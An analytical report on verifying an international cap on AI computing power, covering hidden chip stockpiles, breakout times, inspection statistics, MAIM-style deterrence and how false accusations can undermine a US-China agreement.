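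A supplement to the plan, as quoted by a reader, estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. This is an 80 percent confidence interval, and it assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The lower end falls within the MIRI author's guess, and the upper end is more than five times the top of that guess.

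The estimate refers only to "unambiguous" evidence. It does not rule out hints, rumours or odd purchasing records, and a government would have to decide what to do about those.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports the project's calculation that a hidden programme would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive strategic advantage. The blog's author wrote some of Plan A's text, so he is well informed but not independent. He describes the hidden chips as 1.5 percent of China's total, while the supplement gives its range as a share of the world's. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the number of AI accelerators at 14.3 million in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025. If China still had about a quarter of the total in 2029, 1.4 percent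 of the world's computing power would be nearly 6 percent of China's, almost four times the blog's figure.

Plan A expects a covert project to progress slowly, mainly because it would have so few chips. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, says in an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that about 99 percent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare. He argues that a covert project could not keep pace with the open ones, which in the scenario keep improving until 2035. Plan A also aims for most of that improvement to come from additional chips and as little as possible from new algorithms, because a hidden project can use published ideas but cannot obtain new chips in the same way.

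That choice has the drawback Gan's model describes. If the deal collapses, Kokotajlo says, countries might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they had when they stopped. He proposes that governments destroy the data centres built since the deal if it breaks down. This would work only if they followed through when each most wanted the chips.

The authors are also less certain than the phrase "north of a decade" suggests. In an online discussion of the plan, one AI Futures Project author considered a case in which governments impose a stricter ban and dismantle the chip industry, but one country hides 100,000 chips. He suggested that by 2040 the hidden project might be a few years from fully automating AI research, and might have superintelligence a few years after that. He did not think the outcome was obvious.

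### Why the estimates differ

Gan's 12-month catch-up time is an input to his model. He took it and the six-month lag from an example by the group behind Plan A, then chose a diffusion rate to fit both. The short and long estimates therefore come largely from the same people, but the two estimates describe different scenarios. Gan's follower only has to catch up with a leader that has stopped advancing, and the follower's computing power keeps growing. The cheat in Plan A has to reach an intelligence explosion with roughly the chips it hid at the start.

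The two are closer in size. Gan calculates that his follower's own research equals what 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power would produce, so his equations can be applied to a project closer to Plan A's. Only the 12-month figure in the next table is his own result. The other figures follow from his equations and fitted values, assuming the leader stays paused throughout.

| Follower's computing power | Copies from the leader? | Time to draw level with the paused leader | Time to surpass human scientists in every field |
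|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months | Yes | 12 months | 4 years |
| Doubles every six months | No | 20 months | 4 years |
| Fixed | Yes | 15 months | 21 years |
| Fixed | No | 39 months | 23 years |

The estimate depends most on whether the project's goal is to catch up with the leader or to complete the takeoff. With fixed computing power and some copying, the same project needs 15 months to catch up and 21 years to complete the takeoff. The next most important assumption for completing the takeoff is whether the hidden computing power can grow, which would shorten the 21 years to about four. Copying greatly affects the time needed to catch up but hardly changes the time needed to complete the takeoff, because a project that has passed a paused leader has nothing left to copy.

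These figures fit Plan A's estimate reasonably well, but they don't confirm it. They depend on Gan's assumption that AI makes research ten times as fast by the end of the takeoff, and a bigger speed-up would shorten the long race. Plan A's legal projects also publish their research until 2035, which would give a cheat much more to copy. However, hidden chips would wear out, which would slow a cheat down.

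The longer race better describes a small project running on leftover chips. The shorter race fits a major power that secretly restarts its whole national programme, and it matters if even a temporary lead is dangerous. Gan acknowledges that such a lead need not be decisive. In his example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after 36 months and still finishes the takeoff first, at month 39.6.

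### What anyone has measured

Some evidence supports the follower's lag. In mid-2025 the security company Recorded Future estimated from public benchmark ratings that Chinese models were probably three to six months behind American ones. Gan's six months is at the top of that range, but Recorded Future's estimate is old for this field and cannot cover unreleased models. CSIS's chip totals are also estimates, though inspectors could count the chips. Researchers have also studied how much computing power past innovations took.

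Nobody has measured the diffusion rate, which Gan infers from the lag and the assumed catch-up time. In his simplified formula, with a catch-up time of 12 months, a four-month lag implies that 94 percent of the follower's progress comes from copying, and an eight-month lag implies 58 percent. The eventual speed-up from AI research, the share of chips that would escape inspectors and the value governments put on winning are also assumptions or judgements.

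One recent case hints at what partial evidence would look like. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) reports an American official's claim that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, probably in violation of US export controls. The United States believed that the chips were in a data centre in Inner Mongolia but was unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them. Even if the claim is true and American officials did locate a large cluster, the case is weak evidence of how often they would succeed, because a cluster they missed would not have been in the news.

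Better measurements would probably require an agreement letting inspectors count the chips, which the United States and China do not have. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it will happen at 5 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute author would prefer an agreement soon, because inspectors can now concentrate on a few hundred researchers and would have a much harder job once AI systems could do the researchers' work.

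## How a short response window lowers the standard of evidence

If a covert AI project needs several years to succeed, other governments can check a suspicion many times before acting on it. If it needs only a few months, they may have to decide on the weaker evidence of a single warning.

### Three checks or one

Suppose an agreement caps AI computing, and the chance that a particular country is cheating is 1 percent before anyone checks. Inspectors check every three months, counting from the day a violation would have begun. Each check flags 90 percent of violators, but also 5 percent of compliant countries. Stopping a violation takes one month.

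In 10,000 cases like this, the country would be cheating in 100 and complying in 9,900. The first check would flag 90 of the cheating countries and 495 of the compliant ones, so the chance that a flagged country is cheating is 90 out of 585, or about 15 percent. If the errors in different checks are independent, each further positive result multiplies the odds of cheating by 18 (90 percent divided by 5 percent).

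| Positive checks in a row | Cheats flagged every time | Compliant countries flagged every time | Chance that a flagged country is cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 1 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 2 | 81 | 25 | 77% |
| 3 | 73 | 1 | 98% |

If the breakout time is 12 months, as in Gan's main example, the response has to begin by month 11, so leaders can see the results from months three, six and nine. Three positives would make them 98 percent sure. If the breakout time is 4.4 months, Gan's figure for a follower with as much computing power as the leader, the response has to begin by month 3.4. Leaders then see only one result, and if it is positive, they must decide whether to respond when they are about 15 percent sure.

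The shorter window makes both kinds of mistake more common. A government with three results could act whenever at least two were positive, which would catch 97 percent of cheats and wrongly accuse fewer than 1 percent of compliant countries. A government that has only one result, and acts if it is positive, catches 90 percent of cheats and wrongly accuses 5 percent of compliant countries.

How much evidence leaders have depends partly on how often inspectors check. Monthly checks of the same quality would give them three results even in the 4.4-month case. But a month-old project may leave fewer traces, and in Gan's model countries reject an agreement if monitoring costs them too much.

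### Why the bar falls as a deadline nears

While working for the American war effort in the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed the standard method for weighing evidence that arrives piece by piece. An inspector using it to check a country's compliance keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the results are if the country is cheating than if it is complying. The inspector accuses the country if the ratio rises above about (1 − β)/α, clears it if the ratio falls below about β/(1 − α), and otherwise keeps checking. Here α is the acceptable chance of accusing a compliant country, and β is the acceptable chance of clearing a cheat.

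With α at 1 percent and β at 10 percent, the ratio has to reach 90 before the inspector accuses anyone. One positive check gives a ratio of 18 and two give 324, so an accusation takes at least two positive checks, or six months. Wald's inspector can wait that long because the basic test has no deadline.

Peter Frazier and Angela Yu proved in 2007 that, for a large class of deadlines, a decision-maker should demand less evidence as time passes. The evidence required also falls in the inspection example. Suppose that acting against a compliant country would do 10 units of harm and acting against a cheat would prevent a net 90 units, so the government should act if it puts the chance of cheating above 10 percent. Suppose also that waiting does no harm as long as the government acts before the deadline. The government then has no reason to act early unless even clean results from every remaining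 check would leave its estimate above 10 percent.

| Checks still to come | Probability above which waiting is pointless |
|---|---|
| 2 | 91% |
| 1 | 51% |
| 0 | 10% |

A government that is 15 percent sure a threat is real should wait if it can expect two more checks and act if it can expect none, even though the evidence and the stakes are the same in both cases.

The threshold for action does not fall below 10 percent, because it depends on how much harm a mistaken action and a missed violation would each do, not on the date. If both did equal harm, the threshold would be 50 percent. The government with only one check should then do nothing at 15 percent, even at the last moment, and it would miss every cheat. A short window therefore leads to action on weak evidence only if mistaken action does fairly little harm; otherwise it leads to missed violations.

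### Checks that share an error

The 98 percent figure assumes the checks are independent. Suppose one compliant country in a hundred has something harmless that sets off every check, such as a weather-forecasting centre that uses as much electricity as an AI data centre. Each check still flags 5 percent of compliant countries overall. But all three checks now flag about 100 compliant countries along with the 73 cheats, so the chance that a country flagged by all three is cheating is only 42 percent.

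If every false positive had a lasting cause like this and each check still caught cheats at random, three positives would be even weaker evidence than one. The same 495 compliant countries would test positive every time, while the number of cheats that did so would fall from 90 with one check to 73 with three. A longer window would then not protect an innocent country from repeated positives.

Intelligence agencies have treated reports from a single human source as if they were independent evidence. Curveball's many reports on Iraq, for example, all depended on one man's honesty. In the AI case, satellite images, electricity records and chip sales could all mislead analysts who started with the wrong idea of what a hidden data centre looks like, so they might not be three independent sources. Checks that find nothing can share an error too, since a project that has evaded one kind of check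 will probably evade it again. A visit or a whistleblower would be better evidence than another reading from the same instrument.

### Who favours acting early

The best-known proposal for early action is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They expect states to deter each other from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the projects that would build it. The threatened actions would begin with covert sabotage and cyberattacks, and could escalate to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. They deny advocating attacks, and compare their work to Cold War analysis of mutual nuclear destruction.

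Under MAIM, unlike in nuclear deterrence, a state attacks first. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state disrupts a rival's project when it perceives an imminent threat. They suggest "intelligence recursion", or AI research carried out entirely by AI systems, as a red line, but do not specify how sure a state should be that a rival has crossed it. Their reasoning partly resembles Cheney's, since they argue that states "cannot base their national security on the hope" that AI companies are wrong about automated research.

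*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), allows "Protective Actions" when there is "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or imminently intends to. These actions range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. They are meant as a last resort, after steps such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. However, the requirement to try milder steps first does not apply in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", and a short response window would make almost every serious suspicion time-sensitive.

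Scher and colleagues attach no probability to "credible evidence". They use almost the same phrase, "credible information", for the evidence needed to inspect a suspected site. A strike must also be necessary and proportionate, but a council reviews it only afterwards.

One of the MIRI authors has described the likely atmosphere as "verification at gunpoint". World leaders would demand that other countries prove they were not doing dangerous AI work, and would destroy the AI infrastructure of any country that could not. The author does not expect literal guns at inspections, and thinks that frightened governments would spend billions on better ways to prove compliance. Even so, the accused country would bear the burden of proof, and an innocent country could meet it only if those methods worked.

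MIRI's researchers also want to give governments more time. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) write that states must be able to detect and respond to dangerous AI development in less than any country's breakout time. They suggest closer monitoring to speed up detection, and dismantling data centres and chip factories to slow any country that cheats. The draft treaty instead leaves monitored chips in use, although Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country without chips or factories might take a decade or more to build what it needed.

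Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Yudkowsky called in Time magazine in 2023 for an international moratorium whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." That is an extreme position on enforcement, but it applies to a data centre already known to be rogue and does not address what a government should do about one that is 15 percent likely to exist.

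After DeepSeek surprised Americans with a powerful model, Michael Kuiken said in a talk that he assumed China's best AI was "behind the curtain", and added, "We should assume that at all times" (Washington Times, 2025). Kuiken is a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. He was arguing for more American spending on the AI race, and the report doesn't mention accusing or attacking China. The assumption is fairly harmless as a reason to fund research. It would be a serious problem under a compute cap, because no inspection would reassure an official who always assumes hidden capability.

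### The argument for a low bar

None of these writers explicitly defends attacking on a 15 percent suspicion. But their positions suggest an argument for acting on weak evidence:

1. The loss from a successful covert project would be extreme.
2. Confirmation would come too late to prevent that loss.
3. Acting on early evidence would stop the project.
4. Acting against a compliant country would cost far less than missing a real violation.
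5. Therefore governments should act on weak evidence.

How weak the evidence can be depends on the losses at stake. At the example's 15 percent probability, acting is worthwhile only if stopping a real project averts a net loss at least 5.5 times as large as the loss from acting by mistake.

#### Would the loss be extreme?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state with sole access to superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that even nuclear deterrence might fail. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, collects the arguments on both sides in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He points out that an early superintelligence might still struggle to disable every nuclear weapon, because governments can keep their command systems off outside networks, and that dozens of warheads might survive. He estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China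 would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.

Even if superintelligence would be catastrophic, most violations would not produce it. The MIRI draft bans clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites. It estimates that 16 H100s would need about two years to complete a training run of the prohibited size. A government that found 20 undeclared chips would have found a violation, but hardly an emergency. If one violation in ten would lead to superintelligence, a 15 percent chance of a violation means a 1.5 percent chance of catastrophe.

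#### Would confirmation come too late?

*Refining MAIM* notes that some people expect automated AI research to advance too quickly for rivals to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, going from automated research to superintelligence takes months to years, which would leave plenty of time. Both claims are forecasts, since nobody has observed such a process.

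Governments could also speed up confirmation enough to get a second result before the deadline. In the 4.4-month case, about 12 days remain between the first result and the last date for action. The MIRI draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. If the agreement's council orders an inspection, the country must open the suspected site within 24 hours. If the inspection were as accurate as a routine check and independent of it, a positive result would raise the estimate from 15 to 77 percent, and a negative one would lower it to about 2 percent.

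However, the council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so it seems either could block an inspection of its own territory. A refusal would be suspicious, but an innocent country might also refuse in order to protect military secrets. Confirmation is therefore most likely to come too late in a dispute between these two countries, which matter most.

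#### Would action work?

In defence of MAIM, Hendrycks and Khoja say that leading AI projects are easy to sabotage. Their data centres are too big and hot to hide easily underground, their security is lax, and their chips depend on fragile supply chains. This is a good point about openly built projects, but a covert project under a cap would be much smaller, and a government would have to find its data centre before bombing it.

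Sabotage may also only delay a project. *Refining MAIM* observes that developers who discover interference can restore an earlier saved version of their model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. In the essay's war games, which it describes as a limited sample, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this slowed the projects without stopping them.

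Still, a delay would help a government short of evidence. If it could set a suspected project back three months without doing much harm, it could check again before deciding on anything more drastic. This is a reason for small, reversible measures, but a poor one for a strike, which may destroy the evidence along with the project.

#### Would a mistake cost far less?

A mistaken attack on a nuclear power could do far more harm than a mistaken inquiry. Suppose that a nuclear war would be as bad as the loss a government fears, and that a strike would certainly stop a real project. If the government thinks there is a 15 percent chance that the project is real, a strike reduces the expected loss only if its chance of starting such a war is below 15 percent. If the strike might fail, the acceptable risk of war is lower still. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct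 conflict. That record is reassuring, but it also leaves almost no experience from which to estimate how a nuclear power would respond to an attack on its data centres.

Scher and colleagues try to limit the harm from mistakes by having treaty members promise not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions. An innocent country might not keep that promise after foreign missiles destroyed its computers.

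Mistakes would also recur. With a check every three months and a 5 percent false positive rate, a compliant country would be flagged about once every five years on average. A government that launched a strike after every positive result would attack innocent countries that often, and would also damage the agreement. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for inquiries and inspections but doubtful for strikes.

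### Can governments see enough?

Real checks may be less reliable than those in the example. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that governments cannot observe a rival's progress reliably enough for MAIM to work. Governments would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, but new algorithms or more efficient use of data could matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 partly because it needed much less infrastructure than leading American models.

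Progress might come in bursts that end before spies understand them, and monitoring would have to cover many companies and sites. A state afraid of sabotage would have good reason to spread false information that understated its progress. The spying could itself raise tensions, since agents who can see how far a rival has got can also steal what it has learned.

Arnold describes a false alarm in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging towards superintelligence, but China is preparing a national cloud-computing service. The United States sabotages the project and China retaliates. Missing a real breakthrough could be just as serious, so a frightened government has to choose between waiting for better information and attacking before it is too late. Each side has a further reason to strike first if it thinks the other is about to attack.

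Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* questions the common assumption that great powers could tell when a rival was close to superintelligence.

Poor visibility also limits what leaders can learn in a long window. Suppose each check flagged only 60 percent of violators and 20 percent of compliant countries. One positive result would raise the probability of cheating from 1 percent to about 3 percent, and three independent positives would raise it only to 21 percent. Leaders with a 12-month breakout time would be only slightly better informed than leaders with 4.4 months and one good check.

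Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs plausibly "would drive states toward early or miscalculated escalation", but expect MAIM to reduce the risk. States would clarify their limits through continual talks, and would begin with small acts of sabotage to warn a rival to stop. The threat of more severe action would push countries to accept inspections. They also argue that a vague red line can deter, as the United States has deterred cyberattacks on its power grid without defining exactly what would provoke a response.

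This is a reasonable defence of MAIM as a response to a race that is already happening. It does not solve the problem of evidence, because a vague red line may deter a rival without helping a government tell whether the rival has crossed it. *Refining MAIM* also finds the plan to use threats to obtain inspections circular, because a state can hardly threaten to attack whoever crosses a line if it needs the inspections to know when someone has crossed it. The threat would have to cover something easier to see, such as the construction of large data centres or chip factories. The essay recommends red lines of that kind, which would stop advanced AI development earlier and give up some of its benefits.

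### From the model to real leaders

As the example shows, one check of this quality cannot raise a 1 percent suspicion above about 15 percent. Whether a president would order an attack at 15 percent is a separate question. No government has ever faced a suspected breach of an international compute cap, so predictions about what leaders would do depend on analogies.

The analogies conflict. Cheney's remark suggests that officials who fear a catastrophe will disregard probability. But Bush declined to bomb Syria's reactor despite strong evidence, and Clinton's government negotiated a visit to the suspicious tunnels in North Korea. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran's main sites were well known and had been under inspection for years. There might be much less evidence of a hidden AI project.

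Delaney puts the chance of a similar sequence at about 25 percent. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would fear being disempowered, about 60 percent that it would then attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months, and about 60 percent that the United States would then back down. These figures are his own judgements, and they concern a country racing openly, so China would have far less doubt that the project existed than a government would have about a covert one.

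There are good reasons to expect states to hesitate. Barnett and Scher note that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime, and that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation between the United States and China. Delaney thinks leaders might find such attacks psychologically and institutionally hard to begin, even with a strong strategic case. According to *Refining MAIM*, deep uncertainty could lead states to either caution or worst-case thinking. Nobody has shown which response is more likely.

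Leaders under time pressure might also become too sure of their evidence, as they did over Iraq, instead of knowingly acting on a weak suspicion. The government would then probably tell the public that there was no doubt, even if it was about to act on a 15 percent chance.

### When it is too late to strike

If the breakout time in the example falls below four months, the project succeeds before anyone can stop it, because the first check comes at month three and the response takes a month. A strike would then do harm without preventing anything, so no probability would be high enough to justify it. As the breakout time gets shorter, leaders have to decide on weaker and weaker evidence, until they no longer have a reason to strike.

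Delaney also argues that sabotage makes most sense when AI advances at an intermediate speed, where he expects progress to take months to years. If the leader advances too quickly, its rival may notice only when it is too late, but if it advances too slowly, it may never gain a decisive lead.

In practice the window may close gradually. A country that had just built superintelligence would need time to turn it into military power, especially if its rivals' nuclear weapons still worked. A late strike might therefore limit the damage, though the attacker would face a stronger opponent.

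A government that expects to have no time to respond once a violation begins may also consider acting beforehand. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. A government that acted this early would have no evidence about a particular violation, only the base rate. With the figures used earlier, acting on a base rate of 1 percent would avert an expected loss of 0.9 and cause an expected loss of 9.9. The government would do better to seek a longer window by negotiating faster inspections or fewer chips on both sides.

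## What false accusations cost an agreement

An agreement to limit AI lasts only if each country expects to do better by complying than by cheating. False accusations weaken the agreement by reducing what a country gains by complying.

### The incentive to comply

Suppose that cheating would gain a country g, and that other governments impose a penalty S on any country they accuse. They punish a cheat with probability d and a compliant country with probability f. A cheat can expect g − dS and a compliant country −fS, so complying is the better choice when

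S(d − f) ≥ g

Let g be 1. If governments act on one positive check like the one in the earlier example, d is 90 percent and f is 5 percent, so a penalty of about 1.2 is enough. If they fear missing a cheat and so act on much weaker signs, d might rise to 99 percent and f to 60 percent. The penalty would then have to be about 2.6, even though the governments would catch more cheats.

| What triggers the penalty | Cheats punished (d) | Compliant countries punished (f) | Penalty needed | Expected loss of a compliant country |
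|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three positive checks in a row | 73% | 0.01% | 1.4 | almost 0 |
| One positive check | 90% | 5% | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| Any weak sign | 99% | 60% | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Anything nobody can rule out | 100% | 100% | no penalty is enough | the whole penalty |

The bottom row shows Cheney's rule taken literally. Nobody can ever rule out a hidden project, so governments would punish every country and none would gain anything by complying. If there is time, waiting for three positive checks instead of acting on one lets more cheaters escape, but the penalty needed to deter cheating is only slightly larger.

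Economists who study courts use the same reasoning. Convicting innocent people weakens deterrence much as acquitting guilty ones does, because it makes obeying the law less worthwhile. In the case of treaties, the risk of false accusations can also keep governments from signing, an option citizens don't have with criminal law. A compliant country that expected to lose 1.5 to false accusations would join only if it expected to gain more than that from the agreement.

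Under this condition, deterrence depends on the gap between d and f, not directly on how likely an accused country is to be guilty. Acting on one positive check deters well, even though 495 of the 585 countries flagged in the earlier example were innocent. As deterrence reduces cheating, the innocent share of flagged countries grows, and if no country cheated, every accusation would be false.

### What research on threats has found

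The political scientist Reid Pauly studies assurance, the credible promise that a party which complies will not be punished. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (Pauly 2024) uses the Iranian nuclear negotiations to argue that threats fail without it. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly 2025) reports that American threats have worked only 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on the estimate. Pauly thinks scholars have paid too much attention to whether targets believe the threat, and too little to whether they believe they can avoid punishment by complying.

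Iraq is the closest of his cases to a false accusation. After the 1991 war it destroyed its weapons programmes and let inspectors in, but it never confessed fully, admitting only what it thought its accusers already knew. During the 1990s its leaders concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam told his advisers that Iraq could "have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors." To him, d and f had become equal, so he had no reason to put up with the inspectors.

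Iraq's own concealment helped cause this, but a full confession might only have raised suspicions that it was hiding more. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls this bind the "cheater's dilemma".

Pauly describes several ways a country can comply and still suffer. The accuser may be using the same punishment to enforce other demands. It may lose control of its allies or its own legislature. It may also learn something from the target's concessions that makes it ask for more. An AI agreement between the United States and China would face all of these risks. Sanctions imposed over a suspected data centre could remain in place after an inspection cleared it, because of a dispute over Taiwan or because Congress would not lift them. In 2017 Congress restricted the president's power to lift sanctions on Russia.

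Pauly's "assurance dilemma" is that steps which make a threat more believable tend to make the promise to hold back if the rival complies less believable. Bombers on alert near a rival's data centres would show that the threat was serious, but the rival might conclude that they would attack even if it complied.

The book's concluding chapter, *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, finds the same problem outside arms control. In 2017 the WannaCry virus locked the files on about 230,000 computers and demanded $300 to $600 for each. A week later only about 300 victims had paid. Many doubted the hackers would restore their files, though some victims presumably had backups. The chapter also cites Andrew Miller's finding that indictments by the International Criminal Court at first substantially reduce attacks on civilians by the groups concerned, but that the attacks return to their earlier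 level if the court does not lift the indictments.

This research supports the deterrence condition but doesn't measure the effect of mistaken evidence, because Pauly's four main cases (South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran) had all pursued nuclear weapons. He also shows that assurance need not be perfect. A broken promise makes the next agreement harder to reach, but evidently not impossible. Libya gave up its programme in 2003 after months of reassurance, and eight years later American and British air power helped to overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. Iran still made a nuclear deal in 2015.

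### False findings in Gan's game

Gan's game assumes that every finding is true. He lists false findings among the omissions that could make agreement harder, but doesn't estimate how much harder. The figures below are this report's own and come from adding false findings to his illustrative example.

With his payoffs of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 1.0 for a race and 3.2 for an unanswered breakout, deterrence needs a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time if no findings are false. Now suppose that a compliant country has a 20 percent chance of drawing a false finding that restarts the race. A year of quarterly checks with a 5 percent error rate would produce nearly that, 18.5 percent. Complying is then worth

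0.8 × 2.5 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 2.2

If cheating leads to a finding in time with probability q, its expected value is 3.2 − 2.2q. This is 2.2 or less only if q is at least 45 percent.

The 45 percent includes cheats caught by luck, through false alarms. If random faults cause these alarms equally often for cheats and compliant countries, inspectors need real evidence against only 32 percent of cheats, because false alarms catch the rest of the 45 percent. If cheats avoid the harmless activities that cause false alarms, inspectors need real evidence against the full 45 percent.

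Even in the milder case, each country's gain from cooperating instead of racing falls from 1.5 to 1.2. Countries will therefore fund less monitoring, and deterrence then needs a longer response window. The next table uses the milder case and Gan's other inputs.

| Chance that a false finding restarts the race | Value of complying | Chance that a cheat must draw a finding | Shortest workable window | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
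|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.50 | 32% | 6.9 months | 18.9 |
| 10% | 2.35 | 39% | 7.7 months | about 16 |
| 20% | 2.20 | 45% | 8.6 months | about 12 |
| 30% | 2.05 | 52% | 9.8 months | about 7 |
| 40% | 1.90 | 59% | 11.5 months | about 2 |
| 50% | 1.75 | 66% | 13.8 months | never possible |

In the harsher case, where false alarms never happen to catch a real cheater, a 20 percent chance of a false restart is enough to prevent the agreement from starting. These results somewhat overstate the damage because, in the game, a race that restarts in the third year counts as no better than one that never stopped.

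False findings also protect cheats, because they make the threat to restart less believable. In Gan's example, a country that keeps waiting while its rival breaks out gets 0.6, and restarting would gain it 0.4. If the rival is innocent and responds by racing too, restarting lowers the country's payoff from 2.5 to 1.0, a loss of 1.5. The action threshold is therefore 1.5/(1.5 + 0.4), or 79 percent. In the earlier inspection example, one positive check gave a probability of 15 percent and two gave 77 percent. Since 77 percent is still below the threshold, a cheat could test positive twice in a row and expect the other country to go on waiting.

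### How errors accumulate

Over ten years of quarterly reviews, with an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm each time, a compliant country has a chance of at least one false alarm of

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ = 87%

Two countries would go through the same 40 reviews in five years, the length of the pause in Plan A. Keeping the chance of any false alarm below 10 percent over that period would require an error rate of about one in 380 per review.

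More members would mean more false alarms. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) imagines an agreement signed by the NATO countries and China. Reviewing all 33 countries quarterly would mean 132 reviews a year, so a 5 percent error rate would produce six or seven false alarms.

Each review also raises a cheat's chance of being caught, but a quick project faces only one or two reviews, while a compliant country faces all 40. Suppose the penalty is the end of the agreement, so it can be imposed only once. A country that cheats during one quarter and complies for the other 39 has a 98.6 percent chance of suffering it at some point, compared with 87 percent for a country that always complies. Because the gap is only 11.5 points, the penalty would have to be about 8.7 times the gain from cheating to deter it, up from 1.2 times with a single review.

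The 87 percent figure depends on the errors being independent. If every false alarm had a lasting cause, such as the weather centre's high power use in the earlier example, about 5 percent of compliant countries would set off an alarm at every review and the rest never would. The countries flagged every time would have little reason to stay in the agreement.

### Retaliation and the fear of being struck first

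A false accusation does the most damage if it leads to an attack on a country with nuclear weapons. In the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, the RAND analyst Karl Mueller considers attacks meant to stop a rival's "real or imagined progress" in AI. He expects that a victim trying to deter such attacks would need to threaten more than equal damage to the attacker's AI industry, because a state that was losing the race might accept an equal exchange. Governments would therefore tend to threaten escalation, and an innocent victim would have the same reasons as a guilty one to carry out the threat.

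In another chapter, the political scientist James Fearon argues that a nuclear-armed state can answer coercion on vital matters by raising the risk of nuclear war, or even by using a few weapons. Mueller thinks this does much to discourage large attacks, but he thinks a subtle or limited attack might carry little risk of a nuclear reply. He also warns that small conflicts can grow.

Sabotage also creates a risk that the accused country will falsely accuse its accuser. Fearon notes that a military that fears cyberattack cannot easily tell an enemy's interference from faults in its own systems. If an innocent country's data centre failed soon after the country was accused of cheating, the country might well blame the accuser and could retaliate for an attack that never happened.

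The accused may also be tempted to strike before its accuser does. Suppose it would lose 100 if it were struck first and 60 if it started the fight. It should strike only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60 percent. If going first reduced its loss to 20, the threshold would be 20 percent. The accuser can work this out too, so it also has reason to fear a first strike and move early.

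This danger depends on how much there is to gain by going first. Fearon doubts that even very advanced AI could give a state high confidence of destroying a well-prepared nuclear force. If he is right, an attacker would probably still lose its cities in retaliation, and the threshold for a nuclear first strike stays close to 100 percent. Data centres and computer networks are easier to disable, so striking them first may be more tempting. Leaders' beliefs matter more than the technical facts. Another contributor to the collection, Miles Brundage, warns that a state may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is close to neutralising its deterrent.

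An accusation can ruin an agreement without any violence. Gan finds that racing remains an equilibrium even when monitoring is good enough to deter cheating, because a country that expects its rival to advance does better by advancing too. Under his payoffs, at the minimum detection rate of 32 percent, complying is no better than cheating even if the rival is certain to comply, so any doubt about the rival makes cheating the better choice. If detection is 40 percent, complying is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 57 percent likely to comply. At 60 percent detection, a 21 percent likelihood is enough.

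A public accusation creates this doubt on both sides. The accuser suspects a hidden project, and the accused suspects that the accuser is preparing to restart. Better detection makes an agreement more resistant to such fears, but Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can itself endanger a country. For example, an innocent government that opens a military computing centre to inspectors may reveal a bombing target to its rival.

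### Warnings that nobody believes

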